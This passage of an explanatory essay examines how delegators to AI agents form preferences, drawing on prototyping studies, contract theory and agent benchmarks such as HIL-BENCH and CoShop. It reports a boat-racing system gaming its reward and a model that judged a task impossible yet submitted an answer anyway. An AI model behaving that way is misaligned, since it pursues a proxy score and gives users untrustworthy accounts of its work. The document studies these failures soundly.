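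Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 software, went further in *No Silver Bullet* (1987). He argued that clients do not know what they want and usually don't know which questions they need to answer. Even with engineers' help, he wrote, they cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly until they have built and tried some versions of it. He therefore saw rapid prototyping, which means quickly making a rough version for the client to try, as one of the most promising ways to improve software. His claim that clients cannot specify a product in advance is a judgement from experience, and he offered no measurements to support it.

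Three years earlier, Barry Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt had published measurements of this kind in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984). Seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the same interactive program for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote specifications before programming, and three built a prototype first. The finished programs had 2,000 to 4,000 instructions.

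The prototyping teams' programs performed about as well as the specifying teams' programs, with roughly 40% less code and 45% less effort. Evaluators also found them easier to learn and use. The specifying teams' programs scored somewhat higher on functionality and robustness (how well a program copes with errors and unexpected input), and their designs were more coherent and easier to integrate.

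The prototyped programs were probably smaller because adding a feature to a prototype takes more work than adding a sentence to a specification. People who have to build something early probably drop more of the features they don't need. The advantage in ease of use fits the idea that users learn what suits them by trying things. Robustness depends more on cases that a quick trial rarely reaches, such as a corrupted file or a number typed in the wrong box, and people who had to write everything down probably thought of more of these. But seven small teams of students cannot settle how large these effects are, and a program of a few thousand instructions is less likely to suffer from a weak design. Specification could become the better choice in a bigger system with many builders, where coherence matters more.

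For the charity's mailing, the experiment suggests that the director should use a sample letter to settle the tone and the mention of the gift. She should use a written rule for donors who have opted out of post, because they never receive a letter for her to look at.

Breaux and Singhal see software development moving back towards written plans. They argue that as AI agents make programs cheaper to produce and engineers see less of the code, more of the work lies in stating and checking what the program should do. But cheaper production also favours prototypes, which make it easier to state what a program should do by giving people a version to react to. Royce was asking customers to pay for ten months of work that they would throw away, whereas an agent may be able to produce a disposable version in an afternoon.

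### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term criteria drift for the way people's standards change as they judge actual outputs. The researchers had built EvalGen, an interface for developers who run one instruction on hundreds or thousands of inputs and need automatic checks on the results. A language model proposes criteria for a good output, such as a length limit, and the developer can edit, delete or add criteria. The model then writes several possible checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer gives sample outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

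Shankar and colleagues had nine people who build products with language models think aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In the example task, GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Six participants started with the suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs before settling on any criteria.

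Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a type of bad output they had not anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For instance, two of them began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. Participants who had graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more.

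The task instruction was not to extract hashtags as entities, which also left a gap that nobody had noticed. One participant thought the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted "Nike" in the list without the hash sign. EvalGen had given both the same check, which only looked for the hash sign and so matched just one of their views. A third participant saw that the outputs handled hashtags inconsistently and began to reconsider what the rule should be, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

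Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. They conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging some outputs. A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour cannot support a claim that general. Most of them were also working on a task the researchers had given them, and developers checking their own product might have started with firmer views. But the grades probably understate how much opinions changed. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. EvalGen also did not let people go back and add a criterion partway through, so they could not make some of the changes they wanted.

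It is unclear whether criteria would settle with more time. The researchers doubt it, since participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and different outputs would presumably prompt further changes. They point out that teachers often revise a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes. Hoeffler and Ariely's microwave experiment gives some reason to think criteria might settle, because people's choices agreed better with their final ratings as the session went on. But those people were choosing from a fixed set of ovens, whereas a language model can always produce a new kind of mistake.

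The two types of drift also deserve different responses. Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of error looks like learning. Relaxing a rule from "all" to "most" might mean that the rule was too strict or that the person had got used to the model's limits, and the study does not show which. An agent that notices its delegator lowering a standard could reasonably ask whether she still wants the original one but assumes it is out of reach.

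The study gives the charity director a reason to look at several letters that differ from one another. People changed "all" to "most" because they saw how outputs varied, which a single letter could not have shown them. She should also be free to revise her judgment of the first letter after reading the tenth.

### Reading a draft that someone else made

Writers, architects and software teams learn from things they have made themselves, but a delegator reads something that the agent made. Hayes's 2012 model of writing, as Galbraith and Baaijen describe it, has four basic processes: proposing ideas, putting them into language, turning the language into text, and evaluating what the other processes produce. A delegator hands over most of the first three and keeps the evaluation.

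Evaluation alone can evidently change what people want. Participants in the EvalGen study had written none of the outputs they graded, and only three had altered the instruction that produced them. A delegator may even have an advantage over a writer, because she has no attachment to the agent's prose and doesn't need to imagine a critical reader. Sommers's experienced writers did imagine one, who had "yet to love their work". One of them tried never to fall in love with a first draft, and waited a day or two before revising because the affection wore off.

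She does lose whatever she would have gained from writing the text herself. Peters's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn* (2025), describes the idea that writing helps people learn in a way that thinking or speaking does not. If Galbraith and Baaijen are right about how sentences draw out a writer's understanding, reading the agent's sentences will not have the same effect, because they do not come from her understanding. The self-monitoring experiments suggest that the loss would vary from person to person. Someone who gets most of her new ideas from making notes might lose little by handing over the writing, provided she still makes the notes, while someone who gets them from writing full text would lose more.

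A finished draft also doesn't show the attempts that failed. Petra learned that six separate classrooms were too small to work with by drawing them. A client who saw only the L shapes wouldn't know this and might ask for six separate classrooms. Similarly, if an agent tries two ways of merging the donor lists and abandons one, a director who sees only the merged list won't know what was wrong with the other. A short note on what the agent tried and rejected would give her some of what she would have learned by doing the work.

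She also cannot react to what the draft leaves out, such as the donors who have opted out of post. If she had merged the lists herself, she might still have overlooked those donors, but she would at least have had the opt-out column in front of her. The most informative drafts will therefore come with a list of the cases the agent excluded or could not handle.

There is little direct evidence on how making a draft or prototype differs from reading or trying one. Sommers asked every writer to suggest revisions to a stranger's essay, but her conclusions concern the writers' own essays. The 1984 experiment cannot show how much of the advantage in ease of use came from what the builders learned by building and how much from the reactions of people who tried the prototype. In a cleaner test, some people would write a draft and others would read one on the same subject, and researchers would compare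 the requirements each group could state.

Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to choose whether to delegate a first draft based on the type of task. The director loses little by not writing 400 thank-you letters, because almost everything she cares about in them is visible on the page. She would lose more by delegating the first draft of the charity's five-year plan, since writing it might be how she finds out what she thinks. She could get some of this back by writing a rough page herself before reading the agent's version, which may otherwise narrow what she can imagine.

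## Why can't all the relevant choices be foreseen?

Writing a rough page first might help the director work out what she thinks about a five-year plan, but it would not have told her about the 140 pairs of donor records that share an address. She could perhaps have decided what to do about them in a minute if anything had suggested the question would come up. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same difficulty in contracts, where two parties try to agree in advance on what each should do in circumstances that neither can fully list.

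### Contracts with gaps

In principle, two parties could sign a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that covers every action and every way events might turn out. Real contracts fall well short of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seller who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties surely don't expect the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the agreement states neither exception.

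*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives three reasons for gaps in contracts. The parties may fail to foresee an event or be unable to describe it, perhaps because there are too many possibilities to think about. They may foresee it but find it too costly to write a term for it. Or a court may be unable to check whether it happened, which would make a term about it useless.

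All of these apply to the director's request. She did not foresee the pairs. She could have foreseen that some donors had died or moved abroad since giving, but writing a rule for every such case didn't seem worth the time. And an instruction to check each address carefully would have been hard to enforce, because she can't tell from a finished letter how carefully the agent checked.

A gap can also be deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties who expect to learn more may sign a partial contract now and plan to renegotiate it, or let a judge supply the missing terms later with better information. On this view, a short brief can be sensible as long as someone fills in the rest.

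### Who decides when a gap appears

Oliver Hart recalled in his Nobel lecture that his work on the limits of contracts began with the question of why one firm would ever buy another when it could contract with it instead. His answer with Sanford Grossman, as ProMarket summarises it, depends on the residual right of control, which is the right to decide what happens to an asset in every situation the contract leaves out. They equated this right with ownership.

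Suppose the charity hires a firm to print its letters, and the press breaks down in December with half the firm's jobs unfinished. If the contract doesn't cover breakdowns, the printing firm decides whose letters go first, a decision the charity would make if it owned the press. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a core result of this research is that control should go to the party whose unwritten decisions have the larger effect on the joint profit.

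They also use Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to carry out one's preferred choice, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. The director has formal authority over the letters, but the agent has real authority over the 140 pairs because it has processed the records and she hasn't seen them. A rule that she decides all unforeseen matters would have no effect unless the agent told her when one arose.

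### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to reinforcement learning, in which a designer trains an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does in each situation. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a group of targets collecting points and never finished the race. The designers wanted it to race well, but the points only partly specified that goal.

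"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" matches the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons reward functions are faulty. Designers can't think of every circumstance, coding each one takes effort, and nobody yet knows how to train a system on some objectives. Designers may also plan to revise the reward as they learn more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that researchers should design systems on that assumption.

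They acknowledge that the comparison has a limit. A human contractor has her own interests and needs an incentive to serve the client, whereas an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle. A conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system then pursues the reward at their expense.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal draws on how law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. For example, a robot might learn to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward for each box. If someone later puts a vase in its path, it will knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker with the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract contains implied terms from law and custom, and she can work out that if she breaks things she will lose money or reputation, or at least be embarrassed. Hadfield-Menell and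 Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a similar way to consult outside norms.

Programming an AI with a fixed list of norms probably would not work, because the right choice can depend on the details of the situation. Suppose an AI is moving boxes and a vase is in its way. A rule to disturb as little as possible would protect the vase, but it would be wrong if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. The answer might change again if the patients considered the vase sacred.

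This was a conjecture in 2018, and it concerned reward functions. A delegator today usually writes instructions in ordinary language for a model that has learned from a large amount of human writing, so the model may supply many implied terms itself. An agent merging the donor lists could infer that people don't expect a charity to reveal their gifts to the neighbours, and that separate letters are therefore safer than joint ones. But this default sends two letters to every married couple among the 140 pairs, and the director may consider that wasteful or cold. Custom narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because the answer also depends on who these donors are and what she wants for them.

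### What it would cost to write everything down

Even when the director can foresee an event, writing a rule for it may not be worth the time. Suppose she can list thirty things that might come up in the mailing, such as a gift in memory of someone or a donor who has died. Each rule takes two minutes to write. If she writes no rule and the event happens, settling it takes ten minutes, because the agent has to explain the case and she has to stop what she is doing to think about it. With these invented figures, a rule saves time on average only if the event has more than a one-in-five chance of happening.

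| Chance of each event | Writing all 30 rules in advance | Settling events as they occur (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |

If each event has a 5% chance of happening, she should expect one or two of the thirty, and waiting saves her 45 minutes. If the chance is 50%, she should expect fifteen, and writing the rules in advance saves an hour and a half. In general, if a rule takes *w* minutes to write and an event with probability *p* takes *s* minutes to settle, she should write the rule when *w* is less than *p* × *s*. Here, she should write rules for events with a chance above 20%.

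Suppose a user can list thirty choices that might come up during a task. Writing a rule for one takes her two minutes, and dealing with one that comes up without a rule takes ten. If three of the choices have a 50% chance of coming up and the rest have a 5% chance, she can write rules for those three in six minutes and expect to spend 13.5 minutes on the others. The total of 19.5 minutes is less than the 60 minutes she would need to write every rule, or the 28.5 she could expect to spend if she wrote none.

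Writing a rule in advance is more worthwhile if the task repeats or a mistake would take long to fix. If she sends the mailing every year and keeps each decision once she has made it, an event with a 5% chance each year has a 23% chance of happening at least once in five years. Settling it only if it happens takes 2.3 minutes on average, slightly more than writing the rule today. The ten-minute figure assumes that the agent notices the event and asks her. If it guesses wrongly and she needs two hours to apologise to donors and send new letters, an event with a 5% chance takes six minutes of her time on average, three times as long as writing the rule.

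However, the calculation applies only to events she can list. The two minutes include the time to word a rule but not the time to think of the event, including the possibilities she considers and rejects. The 140 pairs would not be among the thirty, so she can't calculate whether a rule about them is worth writing.

### Can people contract around what they cannot foresee?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that unforeseen events need not matter, because people care about events only for their payoffs, meaning how well off each person ends up. If the parties can attach probabilities to their possible payoffs, they can write a contract about payoffs now and fill in the physical details once they know them.

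In their simplest example, a buyer will want one unit of some good. The right good will be worth a known amount to her and any other good nothing, but nobody can yet describe the right one. The parties can still sign an efficient contract. The seller later proposes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays that amount or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller then earns money only by finding the right good, and the parties can share the gain through a payment when they sign.

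Usually the parties would also have to report values that no court can check, and either might lie. Maskin's 2002 paper describes a scheme that makes lying unprofitable. In an invented example, a good is worth $100 to the buyer, but she reports $60 because the price rises with the value she reports. The seller may challenge her report. She then pays a fine and must choose between buying the good at $80 and not trading. A buyer who valued it at $60 would decline, but she would gain $20 by buying, which would expose the lie. If she declines, the challenge fails and the seller pays a fine twice as large as hers. With large enough fines, neither party has a reason to lie or to make a false accusation.

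Under the assumptions of Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem, parties who can't describe future events do no worse than parties who can. They might still do worse than with an ideal contract, because a court can't check some facts. The theorem has exceptions. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a widget turns out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he didn't. The buyer doesn't care about the colour, but it is perfect evidence of effort, so parties who foresaw the colours could write a better contract than parties who didn't.

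The main dispute among economists was about renegotiation. If a fine goes to a third party, the buyer and seller would both rather cancel the contract and split the money, so the threat of the fine no longer keeps them honest. Maskin and Tirole replied that the parties could commit not to renegotiate, for instance by registering the contract publicly, and that random fines would work if the parties dislike risk. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) responded with a model meant to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Nevertheless, an article on the economics website VoxEU credits Maskin and Tirole's argument with turning Hart away from the theory of residual control rights that had made him famous.

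An AI agent doesn't normally gain by misleading the director about the pairs, so she doesn't need most of the scheme of challenges and fines. That makes the objection simpler and, if anything, stronger. She doesn't need to foresee the pairs, because she can tell the agent to bring her any choice that comes up, with a proposal she can accept or reject. She loses only the time it takes to answer.

But this arrangement includes a stage during the work, as does every contract in Maskin and Tirole's argument. They show that people who can't foresee an event need not be worse off for it, as long as they can return to the matter when it happens. Their result is compatible with the claim that no opening instruction can settle every choice. An agent that writes all the letters without stopping skips the stage that the theorem requires.

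The theorem also requires the director to forecast her payoffs, which is harder if she has no view yet. Suppose she has a stable but dormant taste about mentioning gift amounts, which a draft will bring out. She can still guess that she has an even chance of liking the sentence, and an agreement to show her a draft loses nothing. If she instead constructs her preference as she reads, her payoff depends on which drafts the agent shows her and how it asks, so there is no fixed payoff for a contract to refer to.

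Maskin's scheme would then punish honest people. It checks the value someone states against a later choice and treats a mismatch as proof of a lie. Yet many people in the experiment by Tversky and colleagues stated prices that didn't match their choices, and they had not lied. Maskin accepts that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs, and hopes for a theory of less than perfectly rational parties. His and Tirole's objection therefore seems right about discovered choices, where the director has firm wishes and lacks only the facts, but doubtful about constructed preferences.

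Even when a choice is discovered, the model assumes that both parties learn what has happened. In delegated work, the agent may have the only record of it, and the arrangement fails if the agent never tells the other party.

### A test with planted gaps

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents raise such matters. The researchers, at the company Scale AI, took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing tests and had experts in each field plant three to five gaps, which they call blockers, in every task. In the database tasks, the agent answers a question by writing a query in SQL, a language for retrieving data. In 42% of the 1,131 blockers, a necessary value is missing, as when a question about "quick pit stops" does not define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, and 22% are contradictory, like a request for schools in northern California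 that names schools in the south.

The annotators stored the answer to each blocker in a separate list, which the agent could reach only by asking. They could not use a gap with an obvious default, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced programmer would guess it. Each blocker also needed a single exact answer that the agent could not find in the other materials or infer from the other answers. Every task went through five or six rounds of human review.

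The researchers then ran two automatic checks. The reference models could pass a task no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, which confirmed that guessing didn't work. At least one model had to come close to passing 90% of the time when given all the answers, which confirmed that the blockers were the main obstacle.

Agents ask questions through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with the list and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". When validated against human judgements, it had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected roughly one valid question in eleven. These errors may have caused some of the agents' failures, but they are too rare to explain the results.

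Ask-F1, the score for asking, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant to a blocker, and recall (*R*) is the share of blockers that those questions resolve. The score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), stays low if either is low. An agent that resolves four out of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%.

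The table shows the results for the four models in the main experiment. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
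| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask. A rough calculation shows how missing a minority of the blockers can cause this. The database tasks have four blockers on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of them. If it resolved each one independently, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. Its actual pass rate was 39.3%.

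The paper also lists results for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the programming tasks, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and had the highest Ask-F1 overall, at 53%. But it still failed most tasks of both kinds. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, is newer than any model listed, so current agents may do better than this.

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 records of failed attempts. The GPT models tended to proceed on a mistaken premise without asking. In one case GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. The researchers found this in 45% of its failures of one type when it had no means of asking, and in 40% when it could ask, though each figure is based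 on only 20 failures.

Training can improve this behaviour. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks of each type. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. It asked better questions and passed more of the tasks held back from training. Training on one type of task also helped with the other, which suggests that the model learned something more general than where database questions tend to be vague. But each comparison used only 30 held-back tasks.

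### When the gaps became visible

Another experiment tested foresight directly by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with only the written request and the tool for asking questions. It could not look at the structure of the database, run queries or read the notes on business terms. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the wording of the request. The agent discovered most missing and ambiguous details only when it reached the relevant part of the database.

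This is good evidence that an agent can't find most of these gaps by reading the request closely, so questions asked before it opens any files would miss them. It is weaker evidence that the agent has to start the work to find them, because the experiment removed all access to the materials at once. An agent that read the database's documentation before asking its questions might have recovered much of the difference. Measuring how much would require a third condition in which the agent could read everything but had to ask all its questions before writing a query.

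The result also comes from one model and one type of task, and the annotators designed the blockers to come up during exploration, so we can't infer from the 11% how many gaps are visible in ordinary requests. The pass rates also don't measure how much harm guessing does in everyday work, because the annotators excluded gaps with a sensible default.

The answers to all 1,131 blockers in *HIL-BENCH* existed before the agent started, since the annotators had taken them out of the tasks or written them down for the list. The person behind a question about quick pit stops always has an exact duration in mind and gives it on request. A real analyst might want to see the spread of times before choosing a figure, but the rule that each blocker must have a single exact answer excludes such unformed preferences. *HIL-BENCH* measures when a gap becomes visible to the agent, but cannot show whether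 a delegator would be ready with an answer.

### Evidence from real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and kept the 16,118 that were supported by the conversation. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of a sample of these.

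The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes. The researchers traced 44% of those misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, to a gap in the instruction. In a typical case, a developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent interpreted the request as a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. In another 11% of episodes, the agent acted before gathering enough information about the project, which is how an agent would miss a choice that surveying the project first would have revealed.

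However, the most common cause, at 36%, was that the agent failed to follow an instruction that was already clear. This affects the comparison of effort, because two minutes spent on a rule are wasted if the agent ignores it. All the figures on causes are uncertain, because the language model's labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time, and it could not determine a cause in 27% of the episodes.

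The researchers' categories also don't distinguish details that developers had in mind but left out from choices they recognised only later. The developer who asked for pagination may have pictured numbered pages from the start, or may have realised that it mattered only on seeing the endless scroll. And because every episode begins with an objection, the study covers only the gaps that developers noticed. If a developer never learned that the agent had chosen between two behaviours, the logs would not show that it had guessed wrong.

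## Can an AI system help someone who is still working out what they want?

Every hidden answer in *HIL-BENCH* existed before the agent started work. Most research on how machines learn people's preferences similarly assumes that a person already knows which option suits her best and picks it most of the time, apart from random slips. A machine can then infer her preferences from her choices. If she keeps arranging her desk the same way, the machine concludes that she likes it that way. But she may still be trying out arrangements, and a better one may never have occurred to her. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) tried to relax the assumption that people already know what they prefer.

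### Helping a person who is learning

The multi-armed bandit is a standard problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing how good each one is. Chan and colleagues divide the player's role between a person and a machine. In each round, the person suggests an option based on everything she has seen so far, and the machine picks either that option or a different one. The person then sees what the machine picked and her reward, which is how much she likes the result. The machine never sees the reward, so it has to infer her reactions from her later suggestions.

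The measure of success is regret, the reward that the pair misses by not picking the best option every time. Over *T* rounds,

*R*(*T*) = Σ (μ* − μ*ₜ*),

where μ* is the average reward from the best option and μ*ₜ* is the average reward from the option the machine picks in round *t*. If the person knows her goal and makes only random slips, helping her is easy. A machine that always picks her most frequent suggestion has a limited expected regret, however long the task lasts. If she is still learning, some regret keeps building up, because even a player who sees every reward has to go on checking the other options now and then.

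The way the charity director learns matters a great deal, as an invented example with two options shows. Suppose she reads 200 draft letters one after another, some stating the amount of the gift and some leaving it out. She will like 80% of the letters that state the amount and 20% of those that don't, but neither she nor the agent knows this. The agent sees only which kind of letter she asks for next. If the agent always stated the amount, she would like 160 of the 200 letters.

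Perhaps she asks for the same kind again whenever she likes a letter and for the other kind whenever she doesn't. Working alone, she switches after one in five letters with the amount and four in five without it, so she spends 80% of her time on the better kind. She likes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of what she reads, or 136 letters. An agent can do better, because it can tell from each request whether she liked the last letter. It can show her five letters of each kind, then stay with the kind she liked more often. This finds the better kind about 98% of the time, and she ends up liking about 155 letters.

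She might instead read two letters of each kind, decide which she prefers, and ask for that kind from then on. Alone, she does better this way, choosing correctly about 90% of the time and liking about 147 letters. The agent can't improve on this because her first four requests follow a fixed plan and the rest are all the same. It learns only which kind she preferred after four letters, and nothing about her later reactions.

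| How the director asks for letters | Letters she likes alone | Letters she likes with the agent's help |
|---|---|---|
| Switches after each letter she dislikes | 136 | 155 |
| Tests each kind twice, then settles | 147 | 147 |

Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are either good or bad. A person who always repeats a choice after a good reward and switches after a bad one would go on making mistakes forever if she worked alone. With the right machine, she can do as well as the best possible player who sees every reward, because her suggestions convey everything she learns. Chan and colleagues also show that, for the machine to find the best of *N* options with a chance of error no greater than *f*, a person's suggestions must convey at least (1 − *f*) log₂ *N* − 1 bits. With 16 possible letter designs and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 2.8 bits, or at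 least three yes-or-no answers.

In one set of experiments, a neural network learned to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. A person using the stay-or-shift rule had an average regret of 3.5 with help, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. Across a range of strategies, regret with help was generally lower when the person's first five suggestions conveyed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

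An AI system's help can also do harm if the system wrongly assumes that the person already knows what she wants. Suppose the director always asks for whichever kind of letter has the better record so far. There is a 4% chance that she dislikes the first letter with an amount and likes the first one without. From then on, letters without an amount have at least one success and letters with an amount have none, so she never asks for an amount again. An agent that follows her most frequent request will never show her a letter with an amount either, so she keeps getting the worse kind.

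The agent can fix this by continuing to show her each kind, but less and less often. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair will then settle on the best option, provided she asks most often for the one with the best record. In their experiments, a machine that assumed the person already knew her goal did worse than no help for four of the five learning strategies. One simulated person usually chose the option with the best record but picked at random 10% of the time. A machine that modelled her correctly raised her total reward by 2.13 over the 50 rounds, while one that assumed she already knew her goal lowered it by 3.95.

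Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the machine chooses between acting and letting the person act. The network usually tried all the options first so that the person could form an opinion, then let her choose, and finally repeated the option she seemed to favour. An agent could do the same with the director, showing her several different letters before giving much weight to her requests, and producing the full mailing only after that.

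None of the simulated strategies came from observing people, which Chan and colleagues call a significant limitation. Each option also has a fixed average reward, so the person discovers a preference she already had. She can also easily judge any option she has tried, which someone new to a subject cannot always do.

### Questions, examples and explanations

A person buying her first pair of hiking boots may not know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. If an agent asks what tread depth she wants, she can't answer, and photographs of boots may not help. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes such shoppers with a model called CoPref. Each shopper has a preference state, the set of features on which she has formed a preference so far. This set usually starts small and grows as the agent talks to her.

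CoPref uses a distinction from the economics of information to sort features into three types, based on what a person needs before she can form a preference.

| Type of feature | What the person needs | What the agent should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Ask a question | Price, size |
| Experience | To see real options | Show examples | The look of a neckline |
| Credence | Some technical knowledge | Give an explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

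A feature enters the preference state when the agent's message refers to it in a way that suits its type. Questions work only for search features, though examples and explanations work for those too. A search feature that the shopper didn't mention is a withheld detail, while experience and credence features are both unformed preferences. Distinguishing experience features from credence features is useful because they call for different kinds of help. The director can probably decide whether to mention the gift by reading two letters. Samples may not be enough for her to choose between coated and uncoated paper, and she may need to learn that an ink signature can smudge on coated paper.

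Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people, mostly young and recruited by word of mouth, who imagined they were shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the price, collar and shoulder style, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

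The study supports the claim that people often need more than a question, and that what they need varies from person to person. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way. The study provides less evidence on whether the help worked, because Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as formed if the person typed anything in the box, and no comparison group faced the question a second time without help. As Lichtenstein and Slovic's students showed, an answer is weak evidence of a preference. A stronger test would check whether the features people had described still mattered to them when they chose a sweater.

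### Testing agents on shoppers who lack preferences

CoShop, a test that Saracay and colleagues built on CoPref, measures whether agents can help users who are still working out what they want. An agent recommends clothes, films or books to simulated users played by language models. Each product type has 100 simulated users, each based on a real person's record of purchases or ratings. The target is the last item that the real person bought or rated highly. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items, and recommends five. The simulated user then picks one, using only the preferences it has formed by that point, and the pair succeeds if the chosen item is the target.

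Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had to develop those preferences in conversation with the shopper, the pair succeeded only 27.6% of the time. The table shows how often each agent and its shoppers succeeded.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
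| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The fall from 94.3% to 27.6% has several causes, including the short conversation and how much the shopper leaves out at first. A result for GPT-5.2 comes closer to isolating the difficulty of helping shoppers who are still working out what they want. GPT-5.2 pairs succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions could bring out every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

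GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, did best on films and books. It typically used all five turns, and its shoppers had formed more of their preferences by the end than any other model's. GPT-5.2 asked many questions at once and ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. One in five of its questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said. It then searched the catalogue at length, but a longer search can't make up for preferences the shopper has not yet formed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tended to end conversations early.

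No model explained technical features unprompted, so shoppers could not form preferences about credence features. The agents did show examples, but often described them using only the features that the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, the share of preferences that GPT-4.1 mini's shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and their success rate rose from 36% to 46%. This suggests that an easy way to improve ordinary work is to point out what a draft does as well as show it. A note beside the sample letter could say that it states the amount, uses the donor's surname and comes from the chair. However, a busy director would soon stop reading a long list of features, whereas a simulated shopper takes in every one.

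Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that CoPref lets a single suitable message form a preference and that its shoppers never forget or revise one. Both simplifications should make the shoppers easier to help than real people. A third simplification matters more to the dispute over whether people construct or discover their preferences. The target item fixes what the shopper will want on every feature, so the agent can reveal a preference but cannot change it. CoPref therefore models discovery, although it is described in terms of construction.

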